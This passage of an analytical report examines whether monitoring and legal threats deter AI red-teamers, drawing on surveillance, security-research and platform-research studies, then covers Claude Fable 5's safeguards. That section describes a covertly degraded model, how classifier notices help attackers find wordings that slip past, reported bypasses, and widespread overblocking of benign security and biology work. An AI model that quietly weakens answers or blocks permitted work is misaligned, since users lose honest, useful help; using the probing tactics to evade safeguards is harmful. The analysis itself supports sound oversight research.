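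There is a similar gap in the American data from 2013. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Snowden leaks lead Americans to scale back online activity, survey finds* (2015), 18% of the adults who knew about the surveillance said they had changed how they used email at least somewhat, and 25% had started using stronger passwords. No more than 10% had taken stronger measures such as encryption or anonymity software.

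Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* measured behaviour directly, using US records of web searches, page visits and privacy tool use from May 2013 to January 2014. In the first week after the disclosures, the share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points, compared with a rise of 1.5 points in the share searching for the royal baby on the day Prince George was born that July. American use of Tor grew by up to 10%, but only in the third to fifth weeks, and by no more than 15,000 people, when 1% of American adults would have been more than two million. Tor use jumped much more that September, as Marthews and Tucker's figures also show, but Preibusch attributes this to cybercriminals misusing the network.

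These figures suggest that few people reacted by moving to anonymous tools, which required some technical skill. They are weak evidence about self-censorship, because someone who stops looking up dirty bombs has no need for Tor and may never search for "privacy". They are therefore compatible with the fall in sensitive Google searches.

People overstate their reactions in surveys partly because saying "I would be more careful" is easier than giving up something useful every day. The question also brings up a threat they seldom think about, and it can suggest that caution is the sensible answer. Preibusch adds that respondents may justify their behaviour after the fact. An AI tester who says in a survey that monitoring would stop them might still run the test once they have an interesting idea and a deadline.

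Studies of people who keep using a service have the opposite problem, because those who quit drop out of the data. Suppose 100 people each run ten tests a month. After a warning, 20 close their accounts and the other 80 cut back to nine tests each. Testing falls by 10% among the remaining accounts, but the total falls by 28%, from 1,000 tests to 720. Some of the 20 who left may now test another company's model. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that users revealed more personal information, and more kinds of it, the longer they used ChatGPT. That may reflect growing trust, but people who were uneasy from the start are also more likely to have left early.

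Some people react to surveillance by becoming more outspoken. In Penney's survey, 15% said that a legal notice would make them more likely to repost the content it targeted. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after its national security law took effect, and found that opponents of the government were more afraid of the law. This fear led them to manage their privacy more tightly and to engage more in politics. Some red-teamers might likewise take a warning as a challenge. In any total, they would partly offset the loss of the cautious ones.

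### Fear of punishment or conformity

The usual explanation of chilling effects is deterrence. In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that people avoid lawful activity because the law is uncertain and a mistake could have serious consequences. Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, extended the idea to surveillance and data gathering, which can create a general atmosphere of risk. The simple model of B, q and L given earlier also assumes deterrence.

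Penney, who had already doubted this explanation in the Wikipedia study, argues instead in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, a 2022 article, that chilling effects are mainly a form of social conformity. When people are unsure how to behave and feel watched, they do what they think others expect of them, even if nobody has threatened them. He has since written a book on the subject. Its opening chapter, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, describes the fall in Wikipedia reading as "clear and compelling evidence" that surveillance chilled tens of millions of people. His data cannot support that number because they count page views, not people.

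The two explanations predict different responses to a warning. Suppose an AI company tells users only that it monitors conversations for misuse and may take action. If people hold back because they fear punishment, those with the most to lose, such as a freelancer who needs the account for work, will hold back most. If they hold back to conform, the size of the loss matters less. They will stick to what they imagine an ordinary user does, and since trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards is unusual, even someone with a spare account might stop.

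Now suppose the company warns specifically that users will be suspended for trying to get instructions for nerve agents, but not for testing the model for bad medical advice. Frightened testers should avoid the first subject and return to the second, provided they believe the company. The effect on people who conform depends on what the warning implies about normal behaviour. If the company says that many users test its medical advice and that it welcomes the results, they may test more than before. If the exemption is in small print on a page about misuse, they may still feel that testing is improper, even though they know they won't lose their accounts.

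Under both explanations, a vague warning discourages a wider range of activity than a precise one, so comparing the two warnings cannot show which explanation is right. Varying only the penalty in the warning would be more informative.

The evidence supports both conformity and deterrence as explanations. In Stoycheff's first experiment, the people who kept unpopular opinions to themselves were those who accepted surveillance, and they presumably feared it less than its critics did. In the second, mentioning national security as the reason for the cookies reduced some of the fear but not the chilling effect. Both results fit conformity better than deterrence. In Penney's survey, a personal legal notice affected speech more than general surveillance did. Deterrence explains this result better, because the notice made a penalty more likely without changing what most people consider normal.

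Experienced red-teamers may be affected more by fear of losing accounts they rely on than by pressure to conform, because their colleagues see breaking a model as ordinary work. Someone who gets one alarming answer from a chatbot and wonders whether to report it has less to lose but no such colleagues. A promise not to ban good-faith testers would address the red-teamers' fear, while the chatbot user may mainly need to hear that reports are welcome.

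### Studies of chatbot users

The recent chatbot studies described here deal with privacy, persuasion and what users reveal about themselves. None of them measures whether people report harmful outputs or ask a chatbot to analyse them.

The clearest example of self-censorship comes from *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), a study of people who share a chatbot account. Some participants avoided certain topics or wrote more politely because others on the account might read their prompts. Some left well-crafted questions in the history to make a good impression. People could be more self-conscious with close friends or siblings than with strangers who had joined to split the cost. This looks more like conformity than fear of punishment, since a sibling's opinion matters more than a stranger's. However, these users were worried about one another rather than the company.

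*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) comes closer to testing a notice. Computer science students carried out realistic tasks in a simulated version of ChatGPT, with and without a panel that stopped each message before it was sent, highlighted sensitive details and offered ways to protect them. The study explores how students reason about protecting those details and does not estimate the size of an effect. The panel also differs from a monitoring notice because it helps users protect themselves, whereas a monitoring notice warns them that someone else may act against them.

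With chatbots too, people seem to disclose more than their stated views on privacy would suggest. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above the contents of their emails. But the people with mental health disorders interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* (2026) said little about privacy, and some had told a chatbot things they were not comfortable telling their therapist. The comparison is loose because the two studies involved different people. It suggests that many users don't think about monitoring while they type, in which case it wouldn't deter them.

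*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,500 people talked to a chatbot after seeing a label saying it was AI, a more specific disclosure that it was trying to persuade them, or no label. The specific disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive, so a short notice can change how people respond. But only 79% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards, compared with 98% for the simple AI label, and 29% of those who saw no label said they had seen one. If monitoring notices work the same way, some users will miss a precise warning and others will believe they received one that the company never sent. An experiment that compares people with and without a notice would then underestimate how much believing they are monitored changes what people do.

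## Legal threats against security and platform researchers

The chatbot studies did not cover the reporting of flaws, but there is evidence from two older groups of outside researchers. Security researchers look for weaknesses in software and devices, and platform researchers collect data from social networks to study what spreads there. Companies have responded to both with lawyers' letters, lawsuits and closed accounts. Like red-teamers, both groups test other people's systems, often against the owner's rules, and then have to decide whether to tell anyone what they found.

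### A survey of 414 security researchers

In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, brought companies, researchers and civil-society groups together to improve the reporting of software flaws. One of the working groups, the Awareness and Adoption Group, surveyed 414 security researchers and 285 technology companies. Its report, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016), found that 60% of the researchers named the threat of legal action as a concern.

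This share comes from a question that listed possible "reasons for hesitation" about reporting a flaw and let respondents tick as many as they liked. It could therefore include people who hesitated briefly and then reported the flaw, as well as people who never reported it. The group's summary overstates the result by describing it as the share who might not work with a company because of legal threats.

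When asked about their usual behaviour, about 92% of the researchers said they reported flaws to the company or through an intermediary, 4% said they went straight to the public, and 4% said they told nobody. At least 56% of the sample therefore worried about legal threats and still usually disclosed what they found. But each person chose the one answer that best described their habits, so a researcher who reported nine flaws and kept quiet about one would not be counted in the 4% who told nobody.

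The sample was also not random. The group publicised the survey through the press, social media and personal contacts, and Rapid7's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016), a blog post by a security company, linked openly to both questionnaires. The group expected respondents to have more experience of disclosure than researchers in general. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, which would raise the 60%. People who had left the field because of a threat were unlikely to see the survey, which would lower both the 60% and the 4%. About 17% of respondents described themselves as accidental finders, the closest equivalent to a chatbot user who stumbles on a harmful answer.

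### Asking 75 companies for permission

A researcher can reduce the legal risk by asking the company first. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, tested how companies react to such requests. They picked one product from each of 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, from start-ups to some of the largest American firms. Four established security researchers then emailed the companies for permission to test the product and, if necessary, get around its security. Two were university professors, and the other two worked independently, one in the United States and one in the European Union. If a company did not answer, all but the American independent researcher followed up with a letter to its lawyers.

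| Outcome | Academic researchers | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies contacted | 38 | 37 |
| Answered the email | 26 | 6 |
| Answered only after the letter | 4 | 0 |
| Never answered | 8 | 31 |
| Gave permission | 13 | 2 |
| Refused | 5 | 0 |

The academics got permission from 34% of the companies they contacted and the independents from 5%. For their main comparison, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues left out 16 companies that might never have seen the request and six exchanges that the team ended, usually because the company wanted a phone call. The rates were then 39% and 10%, and the difference was still statistically significant. The missing letters from the American independent do not explain the difference, because most of it had already appeared at the email stage.

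Other differences might explain part of the gap. In the main comparison, 15 of the 33 companies that academics contacted had a public policy on reporting flaws, compared with 3 of the 20 that independents contacted. Companies with a policy said yes somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only four people made the requests, and the two professors had together published more than 150 papers, so the study cannot separate the effect of a university job from that of a personal reputation.

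Of the 15 companies that gave permission, 13 set conditions. Most wanted advance warning of the findings, which is normal in this field, but four wanted editorial control over what the researchers published, and two wanted a non-disclosure agreement. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which the consent of the company being tested can remove most of the legal risk but also gives the company a chance to steer the research.

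Three other researchers agreed to send the emails and then withdrew. Two of them feared retaliation from companies that they or their staff often dealt with, some of which also funded their projects. They worried about losing money and goodwill, which a promise not to sue would not protect.

### What researchers give up

The same team also surveyed 110 security researchers, found through security mailing list archives. The invitation mentioned only "challenges" in the work, so the survey was less likely to attract people with experiences of legal threats to report than one presented as being about such threats. However, only 8% of the 1,369 people invited were in the sample.

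Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each of five factors had made them decide against studying a product. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had. They were 1.5 times as likely to strongly agree about legal concerns as about the other four factors, such as a lack of data or time. But 40 of the 110 participants strongly disagreed, also slightly more than the average for the other factors, so legal risk seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others.

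About 22% of respondents had received a legal threat, and two had been defendants in court. Half of those threatened strongly agreed that they had lost a target because of legal concerns, while 29% strongly disagreed. In the written comments, one person described destroying their notes, and another said "I sat on a vuln for a decade". Others released their findings anonymously.

The 38% is only a rough guide to lost research, because a person who avoids one litigious company and studies its competitor would give the same answer as a person who stops testing altogether. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action over their research still agreed that legal concerns had made them drop a target. They may have seen this as ordinary caution rather than fear.

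In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who cover the field. About half of each group had received a legal threat. This is more than double the 22% of 2017, but it does not show that threats have become more common. Doe and Whittaker advertised an open survey about threats, so people who had received one may have been more likely to respond.

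Among survey respondents who had received a legal threat, 63% neither retracted nor changed their work. Across the whole sample, 44% said that fear of threats had affected what they did, although this includes threats from criminals. These figures are compatible because fear has more influence on someone who is still choosing a project. By the time a threat arrives, the researcher has usually done most of the work and has a result to defend, so the benefit of going ahead is high compared with the remaining effort. Fear can also affect people who have never been threatened. One journalist who had received no threats from criminals still avoided writing about certain groups.

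Park and Thomas (2026) give the most detailed accounts in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*. They interviewed 36 British and American researchers with experience of legal risk about 130 projects and incidents, and also spoke to eight professionals who support such researchers. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, describes people who abandoned projects, avoided whole areas of research or "stockpiled" the flaws they found without telling anyone. One researcher turned down a large sum from a stranger who wanted to buy the stockpile and the researcher's silence.

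These interviews show how the deterrence works but not how common it is, because Park and Thomas looked for people who had run into legal risk. *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post by disclose.io, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, goes too far in claiming that stockpiling is happening "at scale". Stockpiling still matters for AI testing, because a red-teamer who is afraid to report a serious jailbreak still has it, and may be tempted to sell it or may have it stolen.

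The interviews also help explain why empty threats work. Researchers said that threats were disruptive and expensive even when the legal basis was doubtful and nobody followed through. A lawyer who had represented many researchers said that a lawyer's involvement was often enough to make a company back down. An independent tester without a lawyer may give in to the same threat.

### X's lawsuit and the end of free data

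In February 2023, Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the year before, told academics that it would end their free access to its application programming interface (API), which had let them download millions of posts a month automatically. In July the company, by then renamed X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused CCDH of improperly accessing data and making false claims about X's moderation.

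X sued CCDH for tens of millions of dollars in damages. A federal judge dismissed the suit and concluded that X had sued "to punish CCDH for criticism, and perhaps to dissuade others", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*. X appealed. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, more than three years after the original complaint, the appeal judges appeared sceptical of X's arguments, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (2026). One of them doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information.

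In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends the right to study technology's effects on society, surveyed 167 academic and civil-society researchers at the request of Reuters (Dang, 2023). Respondents had cancelled 30 projects on X, put 47 on hold, moved 27 to other platforms and continued 47. Of the 167 respondents, 104 (62%) were worried about possible legal action over their findings or use of data.

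According to Dang, most respondents blamed the API changes for cancelling or pausing their work. X had begun charging between $100 and $42,000 a month for data, and nearly every researcher who spoke to Reuters said they could not afford it. Researchers who could not pay would have had to stop even if they had no fear of lawsuits, so this was a loss of access rather than a chilling effect. Tech Policy Press writes that most of the researchers cited fear of being sued, but that does not show that the lawsuit ended about 100 studies. The number of researchers who cited this fear is easy to confuse with the number of cancelled, stalled and relocated projects, because both are 104.

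But the two causes reinforced each other. Without the API, the obvious alternative was scraping, or using software to copy posts from the website. Josephine Lukito, who helped to run the survey, told Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that Musk's readiness to sue deterred researchers from both scraping X and criticising it. One respondent, who had been studying how people on X talk about rape, moved the project to another platform because they worried both about being sued and about whether data collected without the API would be scientifically sound.

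The survey went to the coalition's members and several academic mailing lists, so people with disrupted projects probably had more reason to answer. Reddit was by far the most popular alternative to X, but researchers can move their work to another platform only while it remains accessible, and access was shrinking elsewhere too. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) reports that Reddit introduced usage-based charges in July 2023 and that Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in August 2024.

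Winning in court does not undo the disruption either. In a separate case, two activists sued researchers who had studied election misinformation, accusing them of running a mass censorship programme. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 and an appeals court agreed in November, after about three years of litigation, according to *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026), by one of the defendants. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that the suit had already silenced research by then. In the model of B, q and L, the loss L must therefore include the harm from a case that the researcher wins.

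Facebook acted more directly against a New York University project that had asked volunteers to install a browser extension to collect the political adverts they saw on Facebook. The company sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter in October 2020, which Schaefer and Fiesler (2020) mention in *Legal challenges for research*, an exchange on a mailing list for internet researchers. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021. X closed the account of Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin who had published findings about far-right influence on the platform. Silicon UK (2023) reported that Brown sued X over the closure.

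### Whether protection brought more reports

If fear of lawsuits keeps flaws hidden, a believable promise not to sue should reveal more of them. Security researchers have gained several protections since 2015. Companies have opened bug bounties and published disclosure policies, which tell outsiders how to report a flaw and often what testing is allowed. The US government added a copyright exemption, and the Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 against charging good-faith researchers.

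None of the studies described here counted reports before and after one of these changes, so the evidence is indirect. In the 2017 experiment, companies with disclosure policies were somewhat more willing to allow testing, but this is better evidence of the companies' attitudes than of how many flaws researchers report to them. The companies with policies may also have welcomed outsiders before writing them.

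In the NTIA survey, only 15% of researchers expected money in return for a report, while 70% expected the company to keep them informed. The working group suggested that bounties may help researchers more through clear rules and a formal route for reports than through the money. That may well have been true in 2016, when fewer than one in five of the companies with well-developed procedures offered a bounty. But the survey had no question about whether money influenced which products people tested, and it could not include people who took up the work later because bounties had made it profitable.

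Even a large increase in reports would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company receives 200 reports a year, then launches a bounty with a new reporting address and a promise not to sue, and receives 500 the next year. If the number of active researchers also grew by half, the company would have expected 300 reports anyway. The other 200 could come from the payment, the legal promise or the new address. Some might be reports that researchers would previously have published or sent to an intermediary, so the company would hear about more flaws without researchers having found more. Low-quality reports would also raise the total.

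AI has made counts of vulnerability reports even less informative. According to *Above the Parapets*, Anthropic reported finding 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and developers had fixed only 97 of those vulnerabilities at the time. When vulnerabilities are found this quickly, the number of reports can rise steeply while many researchers are still afraid to send theirs. A fairer test would compare companies that promised not to sue but offered no payment with similar companies that made no promise, over the same months.

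The interviews suggest that legal protection may help researchers less than its supporters hope. Researchers told Park and Thomas that the copyright exemption did not always reassure them. Many improvements rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance, and researchers doubted that these improvements would last. They mentioned contract law most often, because useful tests often break a product's terms of service. A prosecutor's promise not to bring charges does not protect researchers from claims for breach of contract.

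### Losing the account instead of the lawsuit

Terms of service matter even more in AI testing. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. They found large differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were, and particular complications for security research. A tester who runs the same prompts on all five companies' models could therefore comply with one company's terms and breach another's.

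The company that writes these terms also controls access to the model. Someone who buys a router can keep testing it after the manufacturer sends a threatening letter. Researchers who lost X's free data could still read public posts by hand or ask users to donate their data. Chatbot conversations, by contrast, are not public, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) notes. Unless the model has open weights, a researcher therefore needs an account, which the company can restrict.

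Many important AI flaws also appear in ordinary use. A chatbot might encourage a delusion or invent a medicine dose without anyone copying software or breaking a technical lock. Anti-hacking law may have little bearing on tests for such flaws, but the tester still needs an account to check whether the answer recurs, under which conditions, and whether the next version of the model has the same problem. If the company closes the account, the research on that model stops. The company can do this without convincing a judge or making its reasons public, whereas X had to file a complaint in court, which allowed a judge to examine its motives.

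AI testers can also face consequences earlier in their work. Legal threats often arrive when a researcher contacts the company or publishes, and by then there is a finding that a lawyer can defend or a journalist can report. An AI company's classifiers can flag a tester during the first experiments. A tester who loses the account then may have nothing to report and no way to show that the work was worthwhile. A university affiliation, which seems to have helped in 2017, doesn't affect the result when a classifier's only input is the prompts.

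A promise not to sue therefore covers only part of the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tester sees a 0.5% chance of a legal dispute that would cost $100,000 and a 5% chance of losing an account worth $10,000. Each risk has an expected cost of $500, or $1,000 combined, so a test worth $700 to the tester is not worth running. If the company promises not to sue and the tester believes it, the expected cost falls to $500 and the test goes ahead. A test worth $400 still doesn't happen unless the company also promises not to close the account.

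A tester who loses an account can appeal to the company, but the courts may not offer much help. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a US appeals court rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta broke their agreement by cancelling the site's Facebook account. The court held that Meta was acting as a publisher and that Section 230, which shields online services from many lawsuits over content, protected it. An AI company that closes a tester's account might find it harder to argue that it was acting as a publisher, because the tester's conversations were private.

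## Claude Fable 5's hidden and visible safeguards

Testers who keep their accounts still need to know whether the answers come from the model they meant to test, and for a short time in June 2026 some users of Claude Fable 5 could not tell. Anthropic released the model on 9 June with new classifiers for four subjects. When a request concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. When it concerned frontier AI development (work on building the most capable models), Fable 5 answered it, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful without telling the user. Within two days, Anthropic had apologised and begun to replace the hidden safeguard with a visible one.

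### A weaker answer without a notice

Anthropic described only the visible safeguards in its launch announcement. It disclosed the hidden one in a paragraph of the model's system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and risks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted that paragraph on his blog the day after the announcement. In the paragraph, Anthropic wrote that the safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model.

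*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's examples of how it would weaken an answer. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model received it, or add a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, training a small set of parameters to make the model worse at one kind of work.

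The safeguard had narrow targets, which Anthropic named as pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company did not want to speed up other developers whose models might be just as dangerous but have weaker safeguards. The company also says it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms already ban customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the safeguard was meant to stop customers who ignored the ban.

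Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This estimate includes both correct and mistaken interventions. Weakened answers could have been common at those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all of the affected requests, at least 30% of their traffic would have received weakened answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been at least 3%.

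### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard and then changed it

A notice helps people who are trying to get around a classifier. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the ways to word a forbidden request (an invented figure). Someone who tries 20 wordings will get two past it on average, and if every block comes with a notice, they know immediately which two worked. Without notices, they have 20 plausible answers and must work out which ones are sound.

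A visible classifier therefore has to withstand repeated probing, and Anthropic said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that this takes time to get right. A hidden one could cover a narrower set of requests, so Anthropic could release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, though, so a rival laboratory could have run the same task on several models and looked for suspiciously poor results from Fable 5. An independent tester with less money and computing power would have found that harder.

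*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that criticism began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that people researching cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI side of their work.

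The four critics object on grounds of fairness, competition and honesty, and none said they feared a ban. But their complaint that a tool should either do what the user asks or openly decline matters a great deal to testers, who rely on its answers as evidence.

Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see which safeguards exist and why. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, instead of getting secretly weakened answers. Software that connects to Claude directly would receive a reason for each refusal. The company told Goldman that harmless requests might be flagged more often while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notices but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

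Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and replaced the original description of the safeguard. A changelog records the replacement. The original wording is still available in posts that quote it, including Lambert's *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* on Interconnects.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers were visible from the start, so they already had the broad coverage that the company had tried to avoid for AI development. This coverage includes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. For example, if a classifier estimated the chance that each request was harmful, a company might block everything above 50%. With a safety margin, it might block everything above 5%, even though 19 out of 20 requests close to that line would be harmless.

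The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Someone who gets only slightly past the classifier can get answers only to requests inside the margin, which were unlikely to do harm anyway. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension in June, it judged that all the jailbreaks reported by then were of this minor kind.

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The table gives some of its examples.

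| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
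| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing malware, education | Allow, apart from some blocks caused by the safety margin |

"Red teaming" here means simulating attacks on computer systems, not testing an AI model for harmful answers. The list still shows that Anthropic intended to block much of the daily work of professional security testers. Anthropic acknowledged that the legitimate and harmful versions of this work differ in who does it and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot verify either, so it blocks a tester who has the system owner's written permission as well as an attacker who falsely claims to have it.

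### What "less than 5%" counts

Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% of sessions includes correct fallbacks as well as false positives, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. SecurityBrief US quoted a practitioner who misread it as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%.

For some professions the share of sessions with a fallback was probably much higher. If 40 of 1,000 sessions involve security or biology, and only those 40 trigger a fallback, the average is 4%. That is consistent with Anthropic's figure, even though every security researcher and biologist in the example has hit a block. The practitioner in SecurityBrief US reported that legitimate security prompts in their team's tests triggered the safeguards significantly more often than the 5% figure implied. Ordinary terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, often triggered a fallback in those tests.

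Other security researchers described similar experiences. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads an offensive security research team at IBM, complained that the model rejected even requests to read a blog post if they had some connection to security. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger a block. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so that block would be a false positive. These are individual reports, probably from people annoyed enough to post, so they can't show how often such blocks happen. But they are consistent with Anthropic's description of the safeguards as stricter than ideal.

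The hidden safeguard's 0.03% is a share of traffic and the visible safeguards' 5% is a share of sessions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A long session with one flagged request counts in full towards the 5%, but that request would barely affect a share of traffic. The hidden safeguard affected far less of what people did with Fable 5, but the figures do not show that it was more than 150 times rarer.

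### How Anthropic loosened the visible safeguards

The first change was a new cybersecurity classifier, which was in place when Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Anthropic had trained it to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

Fable 5's handling of biology questions improved in August. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all of them blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the overblocking became a running joke and that some users said their sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic then asked experts for advice, rewrote the rules for what the classifier allows, and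 retrained it on new examples.

The change cut biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests by about 85%, counting both mistaken and warranted ones. If nearly every biology question fell back before the change, about one in seven still would after it. The change helped most with questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

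On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed 85% fewer interventions on biology among the improvements, but this appears to be the August change, since Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for the new model. The new change was in cybersecurity. Logan Kelly quoted a company statement that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session on average than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.

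Kelly's blog post also described this as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the interventions avoided may have been correct. Anthropic had changed the rules as well as the classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in human-readable source code, but not in compiled programs, which contain only machine instructions. Some of the 60% reduction may therefore come from allowing work that Anthropic previously blocked on purpose.

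Anthropic draws this distinction because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. The distinction helps a company that checks its own software, but it does less for independent researchers who test someone else's product, such as a router or a phone app, because, like attackers, they often have only the compiled version.

The same system card describes a wider safety margin, which Anthropic chose because Fable 5.1 is more capable, but also fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block". That may exclude harmless requests inside the margin, since Anthropic blocks them intentionally. In June, Anthropic had used the term for those blocks too. Fallbacks on harmless requests affect users the same way under either definition, so users may notice a smaller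 improvement than Anthropic reports.

Anthropic also measured how often the classifiers interrupt defensive work. It sampled security-related conversations from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. This is good evidence that the classifiers became less intrusive for the same requests. The test cannot detect a chilling effect, because people who had stopped asking such questions would not appear in the sample.

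### Tests that measure the safeguard instead of the model

The hidden safeguard left evaluators unable to tell whether the model had failed at a task or the safeguard had weakened its answer. In a hypothetical test of 200 programming tasks, 50 resemble frontier AI development. Fable 5 would normally solve 70% of the tasks in each group, but the safeguard cuts this to 30% on those 50. The model then solves 105 of the other 150 tasks and 15 of the 50, for a total score of 60%. An evaluator who didn't know the safeguard had intervened would publish 60% as the model's ability. A visible fallback would let the evaluator report the two groups separately.

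Running the test again would produce about the same wrong score, because the safeguard would tend to affect the same tasks. If Anthropic later adjusted the classifier, the score could rise or fall even though the model had not changed.

The 60% score reflects what the public can get from Fable 5, so a customer choosing a product could reasonably rely on it. It is misleading for anyone who wants to know how dangerous the underlying model is, for example because an attacker might get past the safeguards or steal the model. One of the risks Anthropic itself assesses is how far AI can speed up AI research, and the hidden safeguard would have made Fable 5 look weaker at this kind of work. Anthropic could avoid the problem by testing Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards, but evaluators with ordinary accounts could not.

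Visible safeguards don't remove the problem completely. In Claude's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically takes over a flagged request, so an evaluator who ignores the notices ends up with a mix of answers from two models. Evaluators who connect their own software to Claude instead get a refusal with a category by default, and they can count these refusals separately.

The same uncertainty affects people who report flaws. Someone who received broken code for training a model could not have known whether the cause was a defect or the safeguard. They might have reported intended behavior to Anthropic, or dismissed a real defect as the safeguard.

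In the simple model of B, q and L, a hidden safeguard lowers B, the benefit the tester expects. The tester with $500 to gain from a test and a $20,000 account to lose would accept at most a 2.5% risk of a ban. If they believe there is a one-in-five chance that a hidden safeguard will make the result worthless, B falls to $400 and the highest risk they would accept falls to 2%. One in five may be much too high, given that Anthropic expected to affect 0.03% of traffic, but a tester has no easy way to check. Testers may also keep doubting their results after the safeguard is removed, since a company that has hidden one safeguard might hide another.

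### Whether anyone stopped testing

None of the accounts described here shows that a tester stopped probing Fable 5 or kept a flaw secret because of its safeguards. Many of the people affected complained in public, often with examples of what the model had blocked. Willison, who criticised the hidden safeguard, was still using Fable 5 that week to plan software and had let it fix bugs in one of his older projects. People who gave up quietly would be much harder to find, so the lack of such cases is only weak evidence that there were none.

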